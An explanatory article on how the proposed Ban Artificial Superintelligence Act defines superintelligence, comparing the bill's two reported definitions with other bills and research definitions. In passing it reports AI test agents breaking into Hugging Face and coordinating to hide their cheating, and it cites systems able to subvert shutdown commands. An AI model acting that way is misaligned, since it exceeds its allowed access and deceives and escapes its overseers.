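# How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence and which AI systems it covers

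## The bill and the two published versions of its definition

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently forbid any person or company to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause work on other very advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules in place, and make a worldwide ban on superintelligence a goal of US foreign policy.

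The scope of the permanent ban depends almost entirely on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors have published two versions of the definition, about three weeks apart. Reporters describe the later one as having a noticeably narrower test of human-level ability.

### From announcement to bill text

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, before releasing its text. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described it as "forthcoming legislation" in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors said they were responding to incidents in which AI companies lost control of their own systems, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Sanders and Casar also released a one-page outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (the September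 3 summary), which contains the first published version of the definition. Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would draw while its full text remained unreleased.

The text followed on Wednesday, September 23, with a section-by-section summary. The sponsors gave the bill first to the Associated Press, which reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and is also worried about superintelligence, did not endorse it. In a statement carried in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar,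 Sanders* (2026), he praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced in Congress. MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, dated its introduction to September 3, when the sponsors were still calling it forthcoming. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, dated it to September 23. That same day, Roll Call described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered", and a bill normally gets its number when a member introduces it. The U.S. Senate (2026) printed an earlier Sanders bill, for a moratorium on new data centers, as S. 4214, and dated both its introduction and its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation to March 25, 2026. As of early December, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no known number,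 committee, or cosponsors beyond the two lawmakers who announced it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when pending bills lapse and the sponsors would have to start again.

### Models, systems and the ordinary meaning of superintelligence

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is what people use. It consists of one or more models and the software around them, which may include a chat window, the company's standing instructions, a search tool and the means to run code. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. The difference matters for a law about capabilities because a model can often do more when it has tools. The September 3 summary defines artificial superintelligence as a kind of system but does not explain how much of the surrounding software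 counts.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary and companies have their own.

Superintelligence ordinarily means something beyond that. Roll Call described it as theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI, which would only match human reasoning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, writes that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. One company founder she interviewed, Guy Zidkia of mylo AI, set the very high bar of surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field".

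A bill's definition of a term replaces the ordinary one, however, and the definition in the September 3 summary sets a lower threshold. A system that only equals human performance can qualify, so much of what people in the field call AGI would count as artificial superintelligence under the bill.

A third usage of "superintelligence" appeared in the same month. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". In that usage, the term covers all AI, including spam filters. The order does not affect how to read the bill, because it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

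### The two versions side by side

The September 3 summary sets out the definition in two bullet points. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans at cognitive work over "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and Sanders and Casar give the example of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

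The following comparison of the two versions relies on press reports for the September 23 text, and reporters may have paraphrased it.

| Element | September 3 summary | September 23 text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| First test: systems not yet at the standard | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | Not reported either way |
| First test: level | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| First test: breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains or tasks" |
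| Link between the tests | "or" | "or" |
| Second test: harm | "disempowerment of humanity" | "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" |
| Second test: US government | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Not reported either way |

The addition of "destruction" looks better supported than some other parts of the right-hand column. Cappelletti, who had the bill before other reporters, described the second test using the exact September 3 wording, "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute", and differed only in what came next. This suggests that Cappelletti copied the sentence from a document. Stan reported the same pair of words, and Roll Call mentioned a system "capable of destroying humanity".

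Only Stan gives the wording "most domains or tasks", but a Senate bill from the previous year, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), uses the same phrase in its own definition of artificial superintelligence. That definition also contains "can easily be modified to exhibit" and "match or exceed". The overlap is too close to be chance. A reporter paraphrasing freely would be unlikely to use the older bill's exact words, so Sanders and Casar's drafters very probably consulted it.

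The shift from "match or exceed" to "exceed" is harder to judge. Cappelletti wrote of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", Stan of one that "beats" human performance, and Roll Call of AI that exceeds human cognition across domains. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, also described it as AI that exceeds human capabilities. But these are all short paraphrases, which could easily have dropped "match". On September 3, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence" in its press release, while the summary published the same day read "match or exceed". The 2025 bill also combines "most domains or tasks" with "match or exceed", so if the drafters returned to its wording for the breadth of the test, they may have kept its level too. It is still most likely that the September 23 text requires a system to exceed humans,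 since all four reports describe it that way.

No report mentions the phrase "can easily be modified" or the reference to the US government, but this is weak evidence that they were removed. A journalist summarizing a definition in one sentence will drop subordinate clauses first, so the two phrases may or may not still be in the definition.

If the reported changes are real, they matter a good deal for borderline systems. The September 3 summary covers a system that only matches a competent person at writing code, reading contracts, planning budgets and all other cognitive work, but the September 23 text, as reported, does not. If cognitive work were artificially divided into a hundred equal domains, a system that beat people in forty of them would do so across a broad range on almost anyone's reading, but not across most. Both changes narrow the first test. The new word in the second test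 slightly widens it, because it forestalls an argument that a system able to kill everyone, but not to take control of anything, falls outside "disempowerment".

The September 3 press release also listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. The definition in that day's summary doesn't mention such abilities. Under the summary, the new agency would instead remove the ability to subvert shutdown commands from a system.

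### Either test is enough

Both versions join the tests with "or", so a system needs to meet only one of them. An AI with broad human-level ability would count as artificial superintelligence under the first test in the September 3 wording, even if it had no prospect of harming anyone. A system that was poor at most things but able to plan and carry out the overthrow of human control would meet the second test.

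According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Its definition requires a system to have, or be easily modifiable to have, "all of the characteristics" on a list. These include matching or exceeding human performance and being able to operate autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives. A system that equalled people at every mental task but could not be made to work for long without supervision would therefore fall outside S. 2938. Sanders and Casar's summary uses nearly the same phrase about human performance but makes it sufficient by itself.

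The ban covers development as well as deployment. According to the September 3 summary, "no person or entity may develop or deploy" a covered system, and Stan reported that the September 23 text bans both building and deploying. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether by selling it to the public or by running it inside a company. A company that trained a covered system would break the law even if it never released the system and kept it on a locked server. The ban also applies to people as well as companies, so not being a business doesn't exempt a university group or a lone programmer.

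### What follows from being covered

The ban is permanent for a system that meets either test, whereas other advanced AI would be paused and then have a route to federal approval. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would "supervise the destruction" of any artificial superintelligence that exists. The summary does not define destruction, which for a trained model would presumably mean deleting every copy of the numbers that make it up. People who violate the ban, or attempt to violate or circumvent it, would face up to 20 years in prison, so a failed effort to build a covered system could also be a crime. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reported that the September 23 text has the same maximum "in some cases". Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the summary does not define but which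 ordinarily means that the state ends a company's legal existence by revoking its charter. By comparison, the penalty in S. 2938 is a fine of at least $1 million for each day that a violation continues, which a large AI company could afford for a long time.

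## The first test: human-level performance across many domains

The first test compares the "cognitive performance and capabilities" of an AI system with those of people. The September 3 summary requires the system to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and the September 23 text, as Stan reported it, requires it to beat them in most. (The bill does now have a number, S. 5493, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) links to the version introduced in the Senate. The account of its first test below still rests on press reports.)

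Anyone applying the test has to divide mental work into domains, choose a human standard for each, measure the system against those standards, and decide whether it passes in enough domains. Sanders and Casar's summary leaves all of this open, and no press report mentions a definition of "human", "domain" or "cognitive" in the later text. The loosest reading would make a good chatbot illegal, while under the strictest no system would meet the test until it could replace all of organized science.

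### Which humans

The lowest standard is a typical adult, which is an odd standard for specialized work because a typical adult can't do most of it. A randomly chosen US adult probably can't translate a lease from Portuguese, read a chest X-ray or repair a database, so software that does these things badly still outperforms them. The typical adult is hard to beat only at things nearly everybody does, such as following a conversation between four people or remembering what the boss wanted last week.

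A higher standard compares the system with a trained professional in each task, such as a radiologist for the X-ray and a translator for the lease. No single person meets this standard across many fields. Suppose that mental work fell into ten domains and that people's abilities in them were unrelated. About one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. Only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth in all ten, and there are about eight billion people. In reality, abilities tend to go together, so such people are more common than this. A system that only equals ordinary professionals, but does so in dozens of professions, is therefore already competent in more fields than any human.

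The standard could also be the best individual. This might mean the best person in each domain, so that the system has to match the world chess champion at chess and a leading mathematician at mathematics. It might instead mean the single most capable person overall, whom the system has to match in every domain. The second standard is much easier to meet, since even a brilliant person is mediocre at most things.

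Finally, "human" could mean humanity as a whole, including what people achieve in large groups over many years, such as designing an airliner. A ban with this standard would apply very late. The September 3 summary requires a human institution to supervise the system's destruction, which would be hard once the system could outperform all human institutions.

As far as anyone has reported, neither version puts an adjective such as "typical" or "expert" before "human". Sanders told Cappelletti that the worry was an AI that "becomes smarter than human beings", which fits several of these readings. The most sensible reading is probably that human performance means the performance of people who ordinarily do the task, which would be nearly everyone for holding a conversation and radiologists for X-rays. Software would then get no credit for beating people who never learned the skill. But the published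 wording doesn't require this reading, and a prosecutor could argue that the standard is the typical adult for every task.

### Matching and exceeding

"Match" covers a tie, unlike "exceed", but ties are hard to identify in practice. If professionals average 84 on an exam and a system averages 82, with a margin of error of three points, the system has matched them on any reasonable view, though it may be slightly worse. "Exceed" at least requires a measurable lead, although neither version specifies how large.

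The reported change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, AI systems usually keep improving after they match humans. A developer whose system equals people at some task will probably soon have one that beats them, so few systems match humans without exceeding them, and those are soon surpassed. Second, the choice of which humans to compare against matters more than the change in wording, because exceeding a typical adult at contract law is far easier than matching a lawyer.

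The test also depends on what counts as better. A system might draft a legal brief in two minutes that a judge would find slightly worse than one a lawyer wrote in two days. Despite the lower quality, the system would produce far more per hour or per dollar. "Performance" could include speed and cost, in which case computers exceeded people at many mental tasks decades ago.

### Domains, tasks and breadth

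A domain is an area of activity, such as law or chess, and a task is a particular piece of work, such as drafting a lease. The September 3 wording joins the two with "or", so breadth of either kind may be enough. For example, a system for law firms might research cases, draft contracts, summarize witness statements and prepare cross-examinations. It works in one domain but performs a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the summary's wording requires nothing more. The same argument would apply to an agent that handles every stage of software engineering.

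If the September 23 text does read "most domains or tasks", it would protect specialized professional tools. An AI system that only does legal work would not meet the test, because legal tasks, though many, are far from most of the tasks that people do with their minds. This change would have a larger effect than dropping "match".

"Most" is hard to apply because it implies a total, which could be counted in several ways. One could list domains and require a system to meet the standard in more than half of them. One could count tasks, but tasks can be divided endlessly; programming could be one task or one for each programming language. Or one could weight tasks by the time people spend on them. A system that excels at mathematics, programming and translation but can't run a shop would do well on a list of academic subjects and badly on a count of working hours. "A broad range" doesn't require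 a total, but it sets no fixed threshold.

### What counts as cognitive

The word "cognitive" excludes purely physical abilities, such as lifting a patient, from the comparison. Many jobs mix cognitive and physical work. In surgery, for example, deciding where to cut is cognitive, and a system could surpass surgeons at that without having hands. The test is about performance and capabilities, so it doesn't matter whether a system really thinks or has experiences.

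Learning is the most consequential borderline case. A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a model whose parameters stay fixed after training improves only to the extent that the surrounding software keeps notes for it. If learning is one domain among many, such a model fails in that domain and can pass in all the others. But if "human cognitive capabilities" includes the ability to learn within every domain, the model might fail the whole test, however well it did on each exam.

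### Four hard cases

A chess engine beats every human at chess, so it exceeds human performance there under any reading of "human" and "exceed", but it fails on breadth. Openings, endgames and puzzles are different tasks, but nobody would call them a broad range, let alone most tasks. A program that mastered a hundred board games would fail for the same reason.

A protein-structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which works out a protein's folded shape from its sequence of building blocks, also fails this test because it works in only one narrow domain. That is true whichever human standard is used. The system is far ahead of an unaided person, since nobody can reliably predict these shapes by thought alone. Its standing against humanity with all its instruments is less clear, because laboratories can determine the shapes with X-rays and expensive microscopes, though a single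 protein sometimes takes months. Leaving such systems out fits the sponsors' stated aims. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

The meaning of "human" determines whether the test covers a chatbot that beats typical adults at most written tasks but loses to professionals at their own work. Such a chatbot writes better letters than most people, scores higher on school exams and plans better holidays, but a good accountant still finds mistakes in its tax advice. The September 3 summary covers it if "human" means a typical adult, since written tasks range very widely, but not if "human" means a professional. Under the typical-adult reading, the September 23 wording doesn't clearly exclude it, because the chatbot exceeds typical adults rather than only matching them.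 The remaining argument for excluding it is that written tasks are less than most of cognition, which includes watching, listening and dealing with people face to face. That argument weakens as developers add cameras and microphones.

A team of agents could pass the test by division of labor, even if each member would fail it alone. For example, a hundred specialist programs could each match professionals in one field and be useless outside it, while a dispatcher sends every question to the right program. A user of the dispatcher would then have access to a system that matches professionals in a hundred fields.

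Agents can also improve their results by checking one another. Suppose an agent answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and a professional 80% of the time. If twenty-five copies answer separately and take a majority vote, the vote is right about 85% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

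Both versions apply to systems, and an AI system can contain more than one model, so a team of agents that one company builds and runs as a single product should count as one system. Otherwise a developer could escape the ban by splitting a covered system into pieces. It is less clear how to treat agents that belong to different companies and happen to cooperate. The sponsors have reason to care about teams, because the Hugging Face incident they cited as a reason for the bill involved over a thousand OpenAI agents, which Axios reported had coordinated and tried to hide their cheating. If a thousand agents count as one competitor, though, it may be fairer to compare them with a large firm than with a single employee.

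### How researchers and other lawmakers define these terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He noted that a chess program does not qualify because it is good only at chess. In a 1998 essay, he had compared superintelligence with "the best human brains in practically every field". The book also covers teams of agents under the term "collective superintelligence", meaning a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips anything that exists today.

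Bostrom's definition is stricter than the first test in both degree and breadth. A system meets it only if it "greatly exceeds" human performance, so matching humans or slightly beating them is not enough, and it must do so in "virtually all" domains rather than "most".

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates an AI system's performance separately from its generality. Competent begins at the median of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th percentile, and Virtuoso at the 99th, while Superhuman means outperforming everyone. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level in most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish as narrow Superhuman systems. The encyclopedia-style article *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) equates only the general Superhuman level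 with artificial superintelligence.

This scale specifies which people a system is compared with, which Sanders and Casar leave open. "Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system gets no credit for translating Portuguese better than someone who doesn't speak it. The September 3 test seems to begin around the scale's Competent level, or lower if the standard is a typical adult.

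In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues later tried to make AGI measurable. They defined it as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks's colleagues included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, the group complained that AGI had become a "constantly moving goalpost". The paper scores AI on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematical ability, visual processing, long-term memory and speed, but not motor skills. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and a system must get the full score to qualify as AGI.

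A system could far outperform educated adults in seven of those ten abilities but be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Applied to those abilities, the September 23 wording would make this system artificial superintelligence, because it would exceed human performance in most domains. Hendrycks and colleagues would not even call it AGI, because it would have no long-term memory. For uneven systems like this, the first test can set a lower bar than a leading definition of AGI.

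Sanders and Casar could have used a stricter definition. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It described superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That wording specifies which humans the AI must outperform, by how much and on how wide a range of tasks. The Statement called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quoted this demand in a draft of the data center moratorium bill, so his staff knew of the Statement.

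The drafters seem to have worked instead from S. 2938, the 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its human comparison adds that the domains or tasks include decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviors, which makes it hard to treat learning as something other than cognition. S. 2938 also requires long-term autonomy and the potential for a system to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Sanders and Casar's later text lists self-modification among its "precursor characteristics", which are abilities treated as signs of approaching superintelligence.

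The looseness of the phrase matters less in S. 2938. As introduced in the Senate, that bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. Officials would use its definition to know what to look for, whereas the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act determines what is a crime.

Another bill, S. 2604 in the U.S. Senate, uses almost the same wording to define *artificial general intelligence* instead of superintelligence. It applies the term to systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most" cognitive work.

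| Definition | Term defined | Level | Compared with | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 summary | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds | "Human", unspecified | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| September 23 text, as reported | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds | "Human", unspecified | Most domains or tasks |
| S. 2938 | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds | "Human", unspecified | Most domains or tasks, plus two other characteristics |
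| S. 2604 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed | "Human", unspecified | Most cognitive work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | Matches or exceeds | A well-educated adult | All ten abilities |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent | AGI | At least equals | The median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, Superhuman | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds | All humans | Most of a wide range of tasks |
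| Bostrom | Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds | Humans | Virtually all domains |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

### Does the first test ban AGI under another name?

Given the table, an obvious objection to the September 3 wording is that a reader who supports the bill because its title refers to superintelligence may be supporting a ban on AGI.

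The definition matters in practice because the ban is permanent. If a company built a system as good as a competent professional at most office work, the system could never get federal approval, even if the company could show that it was safe. An advanced AI system outside the definition could eventually be approved. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence asked instead for a prohibition that could end, on systems that outperform everyone.

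The Act's title refers to superintelligence, but a system can meet this first test by only matching human performance. The sponsors openly included the words "match or exceed" in a one-page public summary, and S. 2938 had already used them under the same heading. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, found that terms for advanced AI often lack clear distinctions and that people use many of them interchangeably. But the review also notes that definitions affect how well a law can be enforced.

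One defense of the wider wording is that human-level systems could soon produce stronger ones. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI that matches human researchers, day and night, and if their work yields a better system, that system can be used to continue the research. This process is known as recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and Casar is plainly worried about it. Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November 2026 and, Reason reports, later called a "skinny bill" against it "a really important priority" for the next Congress. There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

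However, Casar was not defending the words "match or exceed", and the argument supports them only in part. The danger comes from one ability, AI research. The first test would cover a system that equaled people at law, accounting, medicine and music, even if it could contribute little to building its successor. A system that surpassed every human at AI research and did nothing else would be much more dangerous in this respect, but the first test would probably not cover it because its abilities would be too narrow. Concern about self-improvement better supports a rule specifically about AI research. The later text apparently has such a rule, since Reason reports that its precursor characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

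A second defense is that any ban needs a margin of safety. Nobody can measure exactly when a system passes from human-level to far beyond it, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. If the legal limit is set exactly where the danger starts, the first violation may leave no chance to correct it. Sanders made a similar point in a statement that Stan quoted, saying that people racing toward a cliff should "hit the brakes", though he was defending the bill as a whole rather than this phrase.

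*Article II* of the draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also includes a safety margin, but puts it in the restrictions rather than the definition. It defines artificial superintelligence strictly, as AI with sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It then restricts "dangerous AI activities", which include earlier steps towards superintelligence as well as the final one. This keeps "superintelligence" close to its ordinary meaning and still allows early intervention. The September 3 summary instead builds part of its margin into the definition, which puts systems inside that margin under the permanent ban. The summary also pauses other advanced AI, so it would have a margin even without the word "match" in the definition. The need for caution is therefore a good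 reason to control human-level systems, but a weaker reason to call them superintelligence.

The September 23 text, if reporters have paraphrased it correctly, partly answers the objection by narrowing the test, but it still covers much of what researchers call AGI. The Google DeepMind scale classes a general system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults as Expert AGI, two levels below superintelligence. Such a system outperforms the typical professional in most tasks, so it meets the reported test unless "human" means the best individual or humanity collectively. To exclude AGI, the drafters would have to write "all humans" or require a large lead, as the Statement on Superintelligence does.

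A court might let the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" influence whether it measures human-level performance against a typical adult or the best human experts. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and doorknob. The law's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover those chemicals, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them a chemical weapon. The Court also relied heavily on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which would matter much less in a case about AI companies, so a developer with a human-level system could not count on a similarly narrow reading.

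## Systems that could easily be modified to reach the human level

A system can fall under the first test before it reaches the human level, no matter how a court defines that level. The September 3 summary covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the required capabilities. It is unknown whether the September 23 text keeps these words.

President Joe Biden used the phrase before the bill did, in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which applied to general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. The definition, which the think tank CNAS (2023) quoted, included a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. The order required companies to report on these models, but it also set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, so nobody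 had to settle what "easily" meant. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. S. 2938 later reused the phrase, again without explaining "easily".

### Why a ban might cover what a system could become

Without the clause, a company could easily evade the Act by building a covered system, removing one component, such as its long-term memory, and selling the rest. The product would not meet the first test, and customers could quickly put the component back.

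Developers and their customers keep finding better ways to use a model for months after its training ends. A ban based only on a system's abilities on the day of testing would miss abilities that somebody could find a week later.

But the clause needs a limit, because almost anything can become a powerful AI system if the changes are large enough. A developer could replace all the parameters of a weak model with those of a strong one. If a superintelligent model were available online, a programmer could connect a calculator app to it in ten minutes. The calculator would then have been "easily modified" to exceed human performance, and the same could be done to any other program with an internet connection. A sensible court would require the new ability to come mainly from the original system, though the summary doesn't state this requirement.

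### What "easily" leaves open

The summary doesn't specify whether the modification must be easy for an ordinary user, a competent programmer, the developer's research staff or even the AI system. A $200,000 modification is trivial for OpenAI but more than most hobbyists could afford, and ten days of work might be quick for a research team but slow for someone who expects to change a setting. The summary also doesn't specify whether cost is measured in dollars or as a share of the original training cost.

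"Easily" is hardest to interpret when a modification would be cheap and quick but nobody yet knows how to make it. If the word depends on what people know at the time, a system can become illegal when a researcher publishes a paper, even though the system hasn't changed. If it depends on what is possible in principle, a developer can break the law by failing to foresee a discovery.

US gun law has faced a similar problem for decades. The federal definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. A 2022 regulation listed factors for interpreting "readily", including time, expertise, equipment and expense. The Supreme Court upheld that regulation in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), and pointed to a kit from which a novice had made a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. An appeals court had read the word much more broadly in *United States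 v. Smith* (1973), holding that a disabled machine gun could be "readily restored" although the job would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop.

A court could apply those factors to AI, but they would work less well. A gunsmith knows in advance that the finished weapon will fire, whereas someone who modifies an AI model often has to make the change and test it to find out whether it worked.

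### How much each kind of modification adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys improvements made to models after their main training. It expresses each one as a "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by training a bigger model. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Those that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains were measured on selected benchmarks, so a technique with a gain of 20 in arithmetic may not improve a model's performance in law at all.

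**Better prompting** is the easiest modification and used to be one of the most powerful. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before each question, and the score of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Newer models reason through problems without being asked, so they gain less from such prompts. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke and colleagues asked several models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each, with and without a request to think step by step. The request raised the scores of two of OpenAI's reasoning models by about three percentage points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about as much.

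**Tools and agent software** still make a large difference. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested its Kimi K2 Thinking model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. The model scored 23.9% alone and 44.9% with tools such as web search and a way to run code. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) compared two ways of using GPT-4 Turbo to fix problems in real software. The model fixed 1.3% of the problems when it received the relevant files and had to write a repair in one go, and 12.5% when it had software that let it open files, edit them and run tests. Building good agent software takes skill, but once somebody publishes it, others can install it in minutes.

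**More computing time per answer** may require only a change of setting. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, reports results at low, medium and high "reasoning effort", which a user selects with a line of text. From low to high, its score rose from 50% to 93% on a 2025 mathematics contest and from 67% to 80% on graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI for an earlier comparison, scored about 70% on the same science questions, so on this test the change of setting moved the model from slightly below the experts to about 10 points above them. This is hardly a modification, and a prosecutor could say that the system already "exhibits" the higher performance. Unlike with training, the user pays for the extra computing again with every answer.

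**Further training** changes the model itself. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. This raised its score on 30 problems from a difficult US mathematics contest from 8 to 15. When they also made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, it solved 17. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so it used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Alibaba's original training, on up to 18 trillion words and word fragments, took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the standard estimate of six per parameter per word or fragment. The modification therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. This somewhat understates the compute required, because the worked solutions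 came from a stronger Google model, which itself took a lot of compute to build.

**Combining many copies** of a model improves results beyond what tools alone achieve. Kimi K2 Thinking's score rose from 44.9% to 51% when Moonshot AI ran eight attempts at each question in parallel and had the model merge them. Anthropic (2025) reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a lead agent directing several others beat a single agent by 90% on its internal test of research tasks. Such systems are easy to set up but expensive to run, because they used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

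All of these models are now out of date. Models perform better when skilled people use them than in their plainest form, and the size of that gap still applies to current models, though it varies widely from task to task.

### A worked example

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published unusually full figures for one modification in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had finished its main training and correctly answered 15.6% of the questions in the 2024 edition of the same US mathematics contest, well below the average human contestant. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many problems with checkable answers and training made the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. The result, R1-Zero, scored 77.9%, well above the human average. Taking a majority vote over many attempts raised this to 86.7%.

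The reinforcement learning took about 198 hours on 512 chips, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek had spent about 2.79 million chip-hours on training V3, so the modification took 3.6% as many. At the company's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the modification cost about $200,000, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

On a loose reading, "easily" could mean cheaply and quickly compared with building the original system, for someone with the resources of an AI company. DeepSeek-V3-Base could easily be modified in this sense to surpass the average contestant, since the work took eight days and a small fraction of the original cost. A strict reading might require that a competent outsider could do it with a modest budget and published instructions. The modification failed that standard before DeepSeek described its method. Afterwards, a well-funded university group could have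 repeated it, but a lone programmer would have struggled to pay for 512 chips. The s1 modification took only about seven chip-hours, so it would be easy on either reading once the worked solutions were available.

One mathematics contest covers far less than "a broad range of domains or tasks", and R1-Zero was in some respects a worse product because it tended to mix languages in its answers. The clause matters most for a system that is already close to the threshold in many fields. To use invented numbers, a system might beat people in 45 of the hundred equal domains described earlier and narrowly lose in ten more. A modification that let it win in six of those ten would bring the total to 51. If the September 23 text requires "most" domains and still contains the clause, it would already ban the unmodified system, provided that the modification is easy.

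### Models with downloadable weights

OpenAI keeps the weights of its ChatGPT models, meaning the numbers that training produced, on its own servers, so it can refuse requests for further training, watch for misuse or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes weights for download loses this control, because anyone with enough chips can run the model, train it further and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency could supervise a superintelligence's "destruction", but this power would have little effect if thousands of strangers had the weights.

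Under the strict reading, publishing a model also makes more modifications easy, because outsiders can then make them. A closed model and an open one with identical abilities could therefore have different legal status. Under the loose reading, their status would be the same, because the closed model's developer could modify it just as easily.

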